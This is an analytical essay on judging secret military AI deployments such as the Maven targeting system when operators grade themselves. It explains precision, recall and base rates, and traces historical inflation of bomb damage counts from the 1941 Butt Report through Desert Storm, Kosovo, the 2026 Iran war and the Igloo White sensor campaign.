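# Evaluating secret AI deployments when the truth cannot be observed and operators grade themselves

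## What is being evaluated and why the operator's score is not enough

The Maven Smart System is software that the company Palantir builds for the United States military to find, rank and strike targets. It gathers satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports onto one map, marks possible targets, and lets a user compare the weapons within reach and order an attack. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, it grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Language models came later, and users can now question the system in plain English.

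The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 greatly increased the use of Maven. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used it with Anthropic's language model Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The campaign reached about 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Maven had about 50,000 users in January. By 22 September it had more than 100,000, a senior Pentagon official told a conference, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

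Maven is a secret deployment, meaning a system in real use whose existence, design, data or results the government withholds from the public. In Maven's case, it withholds mainly the results. Intelligence agencies and police forces run other secret deployments. The operator, the organisation that runs the system and answers for its results, usually also measures and reports the system's success, which is called self-grading. So an inspector, a legislator's aide or an outside researcher who has to judge such a system nearly always starts from a number the operator produced.

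### What is public about Maven's accuracy

Officials have published a good deal about how much the military uses Maven but very little about how often it is right. *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, published by Breaking Defense, reports that classified usage rose 89 percent from one month to the next during the campaign, and that daily use at one point reached about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). The Pentagon declined to give the outlet specific examples of what this use produced in Iran. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), written for the news agency AFP, reports that the Pentagon and Palantir also declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

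The closest thing to an official grade comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's image-recognition models. Its web page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, lists "key objectives" that Maven has already helped military commands with, including improving model accuracy "to meet or exceed" human performance. The page gives no figures or test conditions, and its wording could describe either a goal or a result.

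Older accuracy figures for Maven conflict. An algorithm sent to the Middle East in December 2017 identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, that its early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. According to 2024 Bloomberg figures cited in Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven does so about 60 percent of the time, or about 30 percent in snow. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, attributes the same figures to Pentagon data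 but applies them to objects and bad weather in general. All of these figures predate the Iran war, and the models have changed since, so they cannot show whether the system was accurate or inaccurate in 2026.

### The basic terms on one table

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "accuracy", which can refer to several quantities. In an invented example, a system examines 10,000 vehicles in satellite images and flags those it classifies as missile launchers.

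| | Launcher in fact | Something else in fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,620 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The two middle columns show the ground truth, which is what was actually the case and what an evaluator uses to mark the output right or wrong. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are truly positive, here 200 of 10,000, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 120 of 300, or 40 percent. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the system flags, here 120 of 200, or 60 percent.

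An operator could truthfully describe this one system as wrong more than half the time, as finding 60 percent of launchers, or as 97 percent accurate, since it classifies 9,740 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. The accuracy figure is the least useful, because a program that flagged nothing would score 98 percent. Maven's early record, in which most detections were wrong, describes precision. The 60 percent for tanks reads more like recall, and the 80 percent from 2017 could be almost any measure. So when an operator quotes a percentage, the first thing to request is the four counts behind it.

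Precision changes with the base rate even when the software stays the same. If this system were used in an area where 2,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would flag about 1,200 launchers and 147 other vehicles. Its precision would rise from 40 to 89 percent. An operator who tests on a parade ground full of launchers and deploys over countryside with few of them can therefore honestly report a precision much higher than the system will have in deployment.

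Someone also has to decide what counts as true. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in a building that had earlier been part of a military complex, according to the media accounts Pigman cites. Software that matched the site to the building in the target file would have identified the building correctly but missed what mattered, who was in it that morning. Whether Maven had any part in choosing that target is not public.

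When the four counts are missing, operators offer a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, was asked how the agency was progressing with AI. He named speed as the best measure of the year and said the delay in producing detections had improved 80 percent. The most striking public measure in the CSIS guide is also one of productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Both gains may be real, but neither provides any of the four counts. The figure of 13,000 doesn't either, because it includes strikes on both true and false targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, described leaders making the same substitution when he told O'Connor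 (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that they had conflated speed and scale with military victory.

### Three difficulties that people run together

Evaluating systems like Maven involves three separate problems, each of which can occur without the other two. Critics often treat secrecy as the whole problem, and defenders often answer that war is uncertain.

Sometimes nobody can observe the correct answer. For example, scholars run a published program on an anonymous Elizabethan play to guess who wrote it. Anyone can read the texts and the code, and the colleagues who check the result have no stake in the answer. They still cannot tell whether the guess is right, because no record of the author survives.

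Sometimes the grader benefits from a high grade. For example, a company that sells a weather app might advertise how often its rain forecasts were right. Anyone can see whether it rained and keep their own tally, but the company chooses which cities and months to count and what qualifies as rain.

Outsiders are sometimes not allowed to see an evaluation. For example, a military test office hides real launchers and decoys on a closed range, flies a detection system over them and scores the system against its own map of their positions. The office knows the truth and gains nothing if the system passes, but the public never sees the result.

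The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Declassifying the stylometry of the play would achieve nothing, because it is already public. An independent auditor would settle the weather app's claims in a week. For the test range, letting a trusted person read the file is enough.

A 2019 strike in Syria had all three at once. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home. The software was right that there was a vehicle, but the images could not show whether the people in it were a threat. The military judged its own strike and rejected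 Barakat's claim, then opened a second review after an investigation by NPR and never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

Secrecy limits the critics as well. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. But Shabibi notes in the companion version, *Maven's dawn* (2026), that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified. Without that number, an outsider can hardly separate Maven's effect from everything else that changed in those wars. The finding counts against the claim that the benefit has been shown, but it does not settle whether there was one.

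People with a legal right to look may also choose not to. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress lacked the detail to know whether a person always approves strikes, and added, "I'm not looking for detail like that," according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. By contrast, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense on 13 July, more than four months after the Minab strike, to demand the complete, unredacted investigation of it.

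### What a success report is worth

How much should a self-grade change an evaluator's mind? The answer depends on how often a failing system would have earned the same report.

Suppose 100 of 200 systems work well enough for their job, and operators report success for 95 percent of the working systems and 80 percent of the failing ones. Operators then report success for 175 systems, of which 95 work, so a success report raises an evaluator's estimate that a system works from 50 percent to about 54 percent. If the same 200 systems instead take a test that 90 percent of working systems and 20 percent of failing systems pass, 110 pass and 90 of those work, so a pass raises the estimate from 50 percent to about 82 percent.

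After a report, the probability that the system works is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), where *p* is the evaluator's probability before the report, *a* is the chance of that report if the system works, and *b* is the chance of the same report if it fails. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is about 1.2 for the self-grade and 4.5 for the test.

| Evidence | Chance if the system works | Chance if it fails | Updated from 50% | Updated from 20% |
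|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator reports success | 95% | 80% | 54% | 23% |
| Operator reports failure | 5% | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| System passes the test | 90% | 20% | 82% | 53% |
| System fails the test | 10% | 80% | 11% | 3% |

As the second row shows, under these assumptions an operator's admission of failure is far more informative than its claim of success, because operators seldom admit failure without cause. This is a reason to take the 2024 figures for Maven seriously. According to Livingstone, they are the Pentagon's own, and they put the software's performance well below a soldier's.

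Collecting more success reports helps less than it seems to. Nine independent reports would provide as much evidence as one passed test, but nine monthly reports from one office using one method are not independent, so they provide less.

The percentages are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for Maven. If failing systems earned a success report only 40 percent of the time, the same report would move the evaluator to 70 percent. The evaluator should therefore focus on estimating *b*, by asking whether a bad system would also have produced each published figure. A count of strikes is poor evidence by this test. User numbers are somewhat better, because users can stop using a system. Kraus writes that the first special operators to receive Maven's software, in Somalia in 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. User numbers are weaker evidence in 2026, because accounts created under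 orders are little guide to what their holders think of the product. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the services to make Maven a permanent programme, and on 1 October the Marine Corps widened its licences, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

### The operator's case for grading itself

Operators have good arguments for grading their own systems. They have access to the data. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and few outsiders are allowed to see any of them. Operators also have people who can tell a launcher from a fuel truck in a grainy image, which a visiting auditor may not be able to do. And they have reason to find out what works, since their own forces suffer some of the harm when a system fails.

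Their record contains evidence for this. According to Manson in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Maven's algorithms performed poorly with snow and tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the American targeting cell gathered new images and had contractors retrain the models overnight. No outside review could have worked at that pace. Breaking Defense reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told an audience at a May exposition that people and machines both make mistakes and that the right team of the two would drastically reduce them. He also stressed his office's diligence in testing its algorithms.

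The argument is strongest when measurement stays inside the organisation and is used to improve the system. It weakens when the same office reports to those who decide its budget, because an office that wants to know the truth may still not want to report it. Stanley's point about cross-checking also depends on having enough time to check. Language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day, and Manson says in GZERO Media (2026) that the ability to verify them is eroding. One officer in Manson's book describes rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A human check of that kind adds little information. Internal checkers are also in short supply. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles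 to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

An evaluator should therefore take the operator's data and expertise and decline its verdict. The work begins with claims the operator has already made, goes on to fresh measurement, and ends in a decision:

1. Find out how the operator counts a success. Bomb damage assessment, the estimate made after a strike of what it hit and with what effect, offers the longest record of such counts, down to the disputed claims from the Iran war.
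2. Compare the claims with a total from outside, such as the number of trucks the enemy could have owned. Igloo White, the American sensor campaign against supply routes in Laos during the Vietnam War, is the standard case.
3. Check whether the system's outputs have shaped the data that seem to confirm it, as happens when police patrol where a program sends them and record the crime they find there.
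4. Where the output is a judgment about the future, get it in writing as a probability and score it once events are known.
5. Estimate error rates from a random sample that includes cases the system did not flag.
6. Plant cases with known answers, and assign people to make the system fail.
7. Collect evidence that the operator does not control.
8. Give the secret records to someone who may lawfully read them and does not answer to the operator.
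9. Decide whether to deploy, restrict or stop the system, on the evidence the earlier steps have produced.

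## How bomb damage counts are produced and why they run high

An evaluator should first find out how the operator arrived at the success figure it already reports. To do this, the evaluator picks individual successes and traces each one from the briefing slide back to the first observation, noting what evidence each person who recorded it had and what rule they applied. Bomb damage assessment (BDA) is good training for this work because air forces have produced damage counts for more than 80 years, and other people have several times checked those counts against photographs, wrecks and inspections on the ground.

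### From the crew's report to the briefing

A damage claim normally passes through six steps:

1. The crew reports what it attacked and what it saw.
2. Someone looks for a recording of the strike, such as cockpit video, drone footage or a later satellite image.
3. A reviewer compares the report with the recording and applies a counting rule, the written or customary rule for what evidence lets a case enter the record as a success.
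4. Analysts estimate the physical damage, for example whether a bridge has lost a span.
5. They judge whether the target has lost its function, which for the bridge means whether trucks can still cross.
6. They estimate the effect on the enemy's whole system, such as whether the army beyond the river is running short of supplies.

Just Security's *What Counts as a Win* describes three questions that a BDA tries to answer, and the last three steps match them. Each step is slower and relies more on judgment than the one before. A satellite photograph can show a collapsed building soon after a strike, but confirming that it was the right building, or that a bunker underneath survived, often takes weeks.

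The answers can differ widely for the same campaign, and a spokesman could truthfully quote any of them. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, spent more than three years examining the 1991 air war against Iraq. GAO's declassified audit, *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), counts attacks on 35 of 52 transport targets, such as bridges and railways, as fully successful. Traffic capacity on the highways from Baghdad to the Kuwait front fell by about 90%. Yet Iraqi troops stayed adequately supplied until the ground war began, because they had stockpiled about 300,000 tons of ammunition in the area and bombing had destroyed only about 10% of it.

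Some success figures are based on an even earlier stage than the crew's report. The Pentagon first gave a 98 percent success rate for Tomahawk cruise missiles in that war, but that rate counted missiles that launched properly, whether or not they hit their targets.

### How a count grows

A loose counting rule affects the whole count. In peacetime, the American wing that flew the F-117 stealth bomber treated a bomb that landed more than 3 feet from its aim point as a gross error and a drop without video as a miss. During the 1991 war, GAO found, the wing counted a hit whenever its officers thought the bomb had probably hurt the enemy. If a bomb missed its assigned bunker in an ammunition depot and hit the one next door, it counted as a hit. The wartime rule made some sense, since a large bomb that lands 4 feet from a radar will still wreck it. But the Air Force told the public in a white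 paper that a bomb that hit the right building in the wrong spot counted as a miss, so readers had reason to assume a much stricter rule than the wing was using.

Double counting can happen without anyone making a mistake. GAO matched strike records to damage reports for 357 Iraqi targets and classed 190 of them as fully successful. Different types of aircraft had often attacked the same target, and the successes listed by aircraft and missile type add up to 395. If the office behind each type had published its own tally, every tally could have been accurate and the total would still have been about double the number of successful targets.

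Decoys and wrecks also add false successes. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), the unclassified summary of the audit, reports that pilots in 1991 said they could not always tell whether a target was a tank or a truck, or whether it had already been destroyed. In Kosovo eight years later, NATO's reviewers found 25 decoys among the 1,102 strikes they accepted. Any decoy that fooled both the pilot and the reviewers is still counted as a vehicle.

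Repairs also make damage counts run high, because a running total of successful strikes never falls when the enemy fixes something. Iraq often repaired the telephone exchanges that bombing had knocked out. Truck counts from Laos have the same weakness.

Failures also leave fewer records than successes. The F-117 wing's database held a measured miss distance for 360 bombs the wing had scored as hits but only 70 it had scored as misses. GAO attributed this to the aircraft's camera, which could not see bombs that landed far away, so nobody could measure the worst misses. Damage reports were also incomplete. The Defense Intelligence Agency assessed targets when US Central Command asked it to, and GAO could match a damage report to only 357 of the 862 targets in the main strike database, so nobody knows whether strikes on the other 505 did better or worse.

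Finally, other decisions usually depend on the count, which puts pressure on the people producing it. The plan for the 1991 war required bombing to cut the Iraqi ground forces to half their effectiveness before the ground attack, so the damage count affected when that attack could start. Budgets also create pressure. *GAO Launches a Dud* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1996) reports that an unnamed GAO author told the New York Times that "the better the F-117 looks, the better the B-2 looks". The B-2 is a costlier stealth bomber. Just Security cites inflated body counts in Vietnam and complaints from analysts during the Obama administration that Central Command pressed them for a rosier picture of the campaign against the Islamic State. This pressure can inflate a count without anyone lying, if tired reviewers settle most of the doubtful cases in the same direction.

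### The Butt Report, 1941

Early in the Second World War, the British bomber force relied almost entirely on its crews' reports of where their bombs had fallen at night, and those reports were encouraging. The force then began fitting bombers with cameras that took a photograph when the bombs were released. In the summer of 1941, David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet Secretariat, compared more than 600 of these photographs, from about 100 raids in June and July, with the crews' claims.

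War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recounts that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The share was two in three over the French ports but one in ten over the industrial Ruhr, and it fell from two in five under a full moon to one in fifteen under a new moon. A crew's claim of a hit was therefore fairly reliable for a French port in moonlight but very unreliable for the Ruhr on a dark night.

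The result was bad, but two features of the design still made the bombers look more accurate than they were. A circle with a radius of five miles covers nearly 80 square miles, so many aircraft that passed this test had still bombed fields. The one-in-three figure also left out aircraft that never attacked because of weather, faults or enemy fire. Of all the aircraft sent out, about one in five passed. Other flaws pushed the result in the opposite direction. Smoke, flares and searchlights often spoiled the photographs, and relatively few aircraft carried cameras, so the sample was not random.

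Senior air force commanders called the Butt Report's statistics faulty and commissioned their own report, which used the damage German bombs had done to British cities to calculate that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. Britain did not have 4,000 bombers, and the forecast provided no new evidence of where the existing force's bombs were landing. Postwar studies supported Butt, finding that 49 percent of the bombs the force dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had fallen in open country. Evaluators should ask for new measurements when an operator responds to a measurement with a projection.

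### Desert Storm: the audit of the F-117

Fifty years later, bombers routinely carried video cameras, and the official claims were far more precise. The Pentagon told Congress that F-117s had dropped 2,040 bombs in the 1991 war and that 80 percent of them had hit. Analysts in the F-117 wing had watched each night's videos and entered the result of every drop in a database. GAO examined that database and looked for recorded hits that its other columns did not support.

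| Problem in the wing's own record | Reported hits |
|---|---|
| A recorded distance between the bomb and its aim point | 360 |
| No video | 96 |
| Faulty video, or video that missed the impact | 69 |
| A remark that contradicts the hit, such as "Dud wpn" | 49 |
| At least one of these problems | 535 |
| None of these problems | 1,142 |
| All reported hits | 1,677 |

Counting only the 1,142 clean hits gives a rate of about 55 percent, so GAO put the true rate between 55 and 80 percent. It could not narrow the range because the wing had lost, mislabelled or recorded over some of the tapes. The lower end is probably too low, because half of the 360 measured distances were under about 16 feet, close enough to wreck many targets, although the largest was about 540 feet. Accepting all 360 and rejecting only the hits with missing or faulty video or contradictory remarks gives a rate of about 72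 percent. Most of the gap between the official figure and GAO's lower bound therefore comes from the definition of a hit.

The wing defended its credit for hits without video by arguing that the F-117 had shown superior accuracy in the war. This was circular, since the hit count was the evidence for the accuracy. Air Force analysts were stricter with other aircraft. Without conclusive video, they credited one of every three tanks claimed by A-10 pilots and one of every two claimed by F-111F pilots. A fixed reduction like this is called a discount factor. It can bring a total closer to the truth if someone has measured how often the claims are wrong. Without that measurement, the size of the reduction is the reviewer's guess.

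Correct percentages can mislead when their denominators differ. F-117s dropped bombs on only 1,702 of 2,271 scheduled strikes, or 75 percent, mostly because of bad weather. GAO multiplied that share by the hit rate for dropped bombs and estimated that a scheduled strike had a 41 to 60 percent chance of hitting its target. But in the letter at the front of the audit, GAO called this range the "bomb hit rate" and compared it with the official 80 percent, which covered only bombs dropped. The Pentagon made a similar mistake in its reply, conceding that the 80 percent was exaggerated but praising the aircraft for putting two of every five bombs delivered on target, when even GAO's lowest estimate for delivered bombs was more than half. Evaluators should recompute an auditor's figures as carefully as the operator's.

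The Air Force's defenders had a serious objection to another part of the audit. Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said GAO had averaged every strike between two damage assessments, so a first-night raid on a heavily defended target counted the same as a later raid on a weakened one. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which the Air Force Association publishes, added that GAO complained about faulty bomb damage assessments and then based critical conclusions on them. Both points weaken GAO's comparisons between types of aircraft, and GAO itself wrote that the data could not separate one weapon's effect from another's on the same target. Neither point affects the F-117 count, which came bomb by bomb from the wing's own records.

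### Desert Storm: tanks and unlisted sites

During the war, Central Command and the CIA disagreed about how much bombing had damaged the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. Central Command estimated from pilot reports and operational data that bombing had eliminated nearly half of the Guard's armoured divisions before the ground attack. CIA analysts looking at satellite images found far less damage. Just Security writes that the ground campaign settled the disagreement, because many of the tanks still worked.

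Later counts support the CIA on the Guard, but less so on the army as a whole. In a 1993 study, the CIA used aerial photographs to find the vehicles that had never moved from their positions during the bombing. It counted all of them as losses to air power, including any that had broken down or been abandoned. Even by this generous rule, the three heavy Guard divisions had lost 13, 23 and 30 percent of their tanks. Nine regular divisions had lost an average of 48 percent. So "nearly half" was about right for the regular army but roughly double the actual share for the Guard.

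Separate evidence is valuable because the CIA had been a party to the dispute. An Army intelligence centre examined 163 tanks that the Iraqis had left behind and found that 78 were either intact or blown up by the Iraqis. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, of which the examiners attributed only 28 to weapons from the air. The examiners studied whatever tanks they could find, so this was not a random sample either. But the two methods had different flaws and both suggested that the early claims were too high. GAO concluded that air power had put out of action less than half of the Iraqi armour in the area.

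For anyone evaluating target-finding software, the most important error of that war was that the counts missed some sites entirely. American planners listed 21 nuclear, biological and chemical weapons sites, and wartime damage assessments concluded that bombing had destroyed 16 of them, or 76 percent, the highest success rate of any target category. After the war, United Nations inspectors inspected more than 60 locations for chemical weapons. Not all of these held weapons, but Iraq eventually admitted that it still had 150,000 chemical munitions. The known nuclear sites that bombing had damaged were fewer than 15 percent of the nuclear facilities the inspectors identified, and GAO judged the overall nuclear programme virtually intact.

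The 76 percent may have been accurate, but it measured only how well the bombers dealt with the list, not the planners' recall. The same applies to a program that nominates targets. If aircraft destroy nine-tenths of what it nominates, that is evidence about the aircraft and perhaps about the program's precision, but not about how many launchers the program missed.

### Kosovo: 120, 93, 26 and 14

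NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days in 1999, and four different counts of the tanks it hit have been in circulation ever since.

| Count | Tanks | Armoured carriers | Artillery | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 | Early estimate |
| Serb army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 | Its own declared losses |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 | Strikes that a second source confirmed |
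| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 | Wrecks in a draft ground survey |

NATO's September figures came from a stricter review than any in 1991. About 200 people worked around the clock for nine weeks on 1,955 mission reports. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), a strike counted only if at least one source besides the crew's report supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite image or a ground observer. To limit double counting, the reviewers also marked any claim within two nautical miles of another vehicle strike as a multiple strike. Nearly half of the mission reports failed the test.

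A separate team of 35 surveyed more than 400 sites on the ground and found 26 destroyed vehicles in the tank category. Newsweek obtained a draft of the survey, reported 14 tanks and accused the Air Force of suppressing the truth. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), the Air Force replied that the draft also listed 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air, so pilots would have reported them as tanks. It added that the team had been sent to study how the munitions worked and had started in early July, when the newest strike site was four weeks old. By then the Serbs had withdrawn with about a hundred heavy transporters for moving tanks. All 26 vehicles left behind were beyond repair, as one would expect if the Serbs had taken everything they could salvage.

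This reply shows convincingly that the 26 is a minimum and includes the 14. It does not establish that NATO destroyed 93 tanks, because the review counted tanks "successfully struck", including any that the Serbs could tow home and repair. Accounts of the episode often miss this distinction. Just Security, for example, writes that a ground team confirmed the 93, but the ground team found the 26, and the 93 came from the review of mission reports. The magazine also has a stake in the answer, and *True Blue* is by a writer who had been an Air Force consultant on the analysis of the campaign. Yugoslavia permanently lost at least 26 tanks, but the total remains uncertain.

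### The case that reviewers accept too little

Operators often argue that reviewers reject real successes, and Kosovo is their best example. NATO's reviewers thought pilots had probably hit another 60 tanks but could not confirm the hits with a second source, as their rule required. If all 60 hits were real, the total would be 153, and the supposedly inflated first estimate of 120 would have been too low. Under this rule, reviewers reject true hits whenever cloud hides the wreck or the enemy removes it before the next satellite pass.

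Undercounting damage can lead to unnecessary strikes. At Tallil airfield in Iraq, pilots hit one bunker with at least seven bombs, although aircraft video showed that the third and fourth had done the required damage. The DIA concluded that crews had flown two unnecessary raids because the information had not reached the planners or they had not understood it. In the opposite error, an Air Force general told Congress that F-117s had destroyed three of four reactors at the Baghdad nuclear research centre on the sixth day of the war, but GAO found that F-117s returned on seven later nights and dropped 66 more bombs. The DIA's last report still recommended further strikes if the aim was to eliminate the site's functions entirely. Repeat strikes are a useful sign that an operator doubts its own claim, but they can also mean, as at Tallil, that planners did not know an earlier strike had succeeded.

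How strict a count should be depends on its use. A commander deciding whether to send pilots back into danger may reasonably accept a probable hit, but someone deciding whether a system deserves more money or wider use should want confirmed hits. In either case, treating unconfirmed claims as failures would bias the count downward. Evaluators should report a range, from confirmed hits alone to all plausible claims, and investigate further if the decision depends on where in that range the true number falls.

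### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 22 June 2025 American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump announced that they had "obliterated" the nuclear programme. In a preliminary assessment that then leaked, the DIA judged with low confidence that the most heavily fortified sites were structurally intact and that Iran had moved its enriched uranium. It had not coordinated the assessment with other agencies. The CIA director countered that credible intelligence showed the programme had been "severely damaged". Just Security notes that officials cited new information without disclosing how well other sources supported it or how confident the analysts were. An outsider could reasonably conclude that the damage was serious and that "obliterated" went beyond the published evidence.

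The same pattern recurred in the larger war of 2026, with more numbers. Officials released their first totals on 8 April, the day after President Trump announced the ceasefire.

| State of affairs | Who said so | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | General Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | About 80% of air defence systems destroyed, over 80% of missile facilities "gone" |
| Start of ceasefire, early April | Officials speaking anonymously | About half of ballistic missiles and their launch systems intact |
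| Early May | Leaked classified assessments | About 70% of mobile launchers and 70% of prewar missiles retained |
| Early May | Leaked classified assessments | Access regained to 30 of 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz |

The official figures come from DefenseScoop's *Pentagon brass tout destruction of Iran's drone arsenal* (2026). CBS News reported the April leak in *Iran's military more capable than Trump administration is publicly acknowledging, sources say*. The New York Times reported the May assessments on 12 May, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*.

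Much of the apparent contradiction arose because the public debate mixed together missiles that were destroyed, inaccessible, or regained. An inaccessible missile sits undamaged behind a collapsed tunnel entrance, and Iran regains it once engineers clear the entrance. American planners had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia, so at many underground sites they sealed the entrances instead of trying to destroy what was inside. A missile in such a tunnel was out of action in April and available again in May, so a count could truthfully list it as lost in the first month and surviving in the second. By early May, according to the assessments, about 90 percent of Iran's underground missile storage and launch facilities were partially or fully operational.

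This may explain why the estimated share of surviving missiles rose from about half to about 70 percent, but the leaks don't confirm it. The two estimates may have used different definitions or sources, or the analysts may have changed their minds. New production is a less likely explanation if the Pentagon was right that it had wrecked Iran's missile factories.

Some of the official and leaked figures do not conflict, because they describe different fleets. Officials told CBS News that about 60 percent of the Revolutionary Guard's fleet survived. That fleet relies on small fast boats and was the one disrupting shipping. The Pentagon responded that 92 percent of the Iranian navy's largest vessels had been destroyed. In other cases, officials moved from counting targets struck to claiming they were destroyed. Caine said American forces had struck more than 450 missile storage sites and 800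 drone storage sites, then said that "all of these systems are gone". He also reported more than 2,000 command-and-control nodes destroyed. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told DefenseScoop that this number might reflect "targets struck rather than capabilities eliminated". A former senior defence official asked what counted as a node, since it could be a radio tower or a headquarters. The same official thought Caine's numbers were a reasonable record of what American forces had hit, but said they left out what Iran still had hidden.

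The leaks need the same scrutiny, because anonymous officials chose what to pass on and the public has not seen the confidence levels or the dissenting views. The leaks still deserve some weight. The director of the DIA told Congress in writing that Iran "retains thousands of missiles" and attack drones. When reporters asked about the May assessments, the White House and Pentagon spokespeople attacked the coverage and repeated that Iran's military had been crushed, but gave no competing count of missiles or launchers.

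### Checklist for tracing a success figure

These questions apply to any AI system whose operator reports a success rate, whether it selects targets, flags travellers or ranks intelligence reports.

1. **Can you trace individual cases?** Choose 20 or 30 reported successes at random yourself and follow each to the first record. If the operator chooses them, you will see its best ones. Ask for the underlying recordings to be preserved on the first day, since the F-117 wing's tapes were partly gone when the auditors came.
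2. **Where does the verb change?** Write down the word used at each step, such as "nominated", "struck", "hit" or "destroyed". If the word becomes stronger and nobody added evidence, the count has grown at that step.
3. **What is the counting rule, and when did it change?** Get it in writing and recalculate the figure under the older or stricter version. A large difference means that the definition is producing much of the success.
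4. **What is the denominator?** Find the cases that dropped out beforehand, including those where the system gave no answer, the mission was called off or nobody checked the result.
5. **Is the second source really separate?** An analyst who confirms an alert by looking at the same image the software used has added a second opinion but no second observation.
6. **How many distinct cases are there?** Match them by place, time and identity, and compare the total with the sum of what each office claims.
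7. **How old is the observation, and can the result be undone?** Ask for the present condition of anything that someone could repair, reopen or replace.
8. **What would a failure look like in the log?** If the operator can show you hundreds of recorded successes and hardly any failures, find out whether staff have a way to enter a failure and a reason to do so.
9. **Who made the list?** A success rate on cases the system selected cannot reveal the cases it missed.
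10. **Who needed the number, and by when?** Compare figures produced before a budget vote, a briefing or the start of a next phase with those the same office produced at quieter times.
11. **What are the lowest and highest defensible figures?** Calculate one from confirmed cases only and one from all plausible claims, and use both in place of the operator's single number.

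## Checking claims against outside totals in the Igloo White campaign

Once evaluators know how an operator counts its successes, they can check whether the claimed number exceeds a total that comes from another source. If a customs agency says its software caught 4,000 stolen cars last year at a port that shipped only 3,000 cars, anyone with the port's records can see that something is wrong. This check requires no access to the secret system. It is much better at ruling claims out than at confirming them, because a false claim can still fall below the total.

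In the Igloo White campaign, the US Air Force used sensors to watch the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of jungle roads through southern Laos that North Vietnam relied on to supply its forces in South Vietnam. The Air Force claimed to have hit more trucks in one season than American diplomats believed North Vietnam owned.

### How the system found trucks

From late 1967, aircraft dropped strings of sensors along the roads. Acoustic sensors hung in the trees or stuck in the ground and picked up engines and voices, while seismic sensors registered vibrations. Their batteries lasted a few weeks, so crews kept dropping more. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) puts the network at about 20,000 sensors. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history of the campaign, reports that the computers could handle only 562 at a time in early 1969, so the 20,000 must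 be a total over several years.

Circling aircraft relayed the signals to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where two IBM computers matched them to a map of the trail. Analysts looked for sensors going off in sequence. If a truck set off sensors 660 feet apart at 30-second intervals, it was travelling at 15 miles an hour and would reach a point one mile ahead in four minutes. In the most automated form of attack, called Commando Bolt, the computer predicted when the trucks would reach an aiming point chosen in advance, and a controller radioed the time to a jet. The crew used radio navigation to bomb that point as the trucks arrived.

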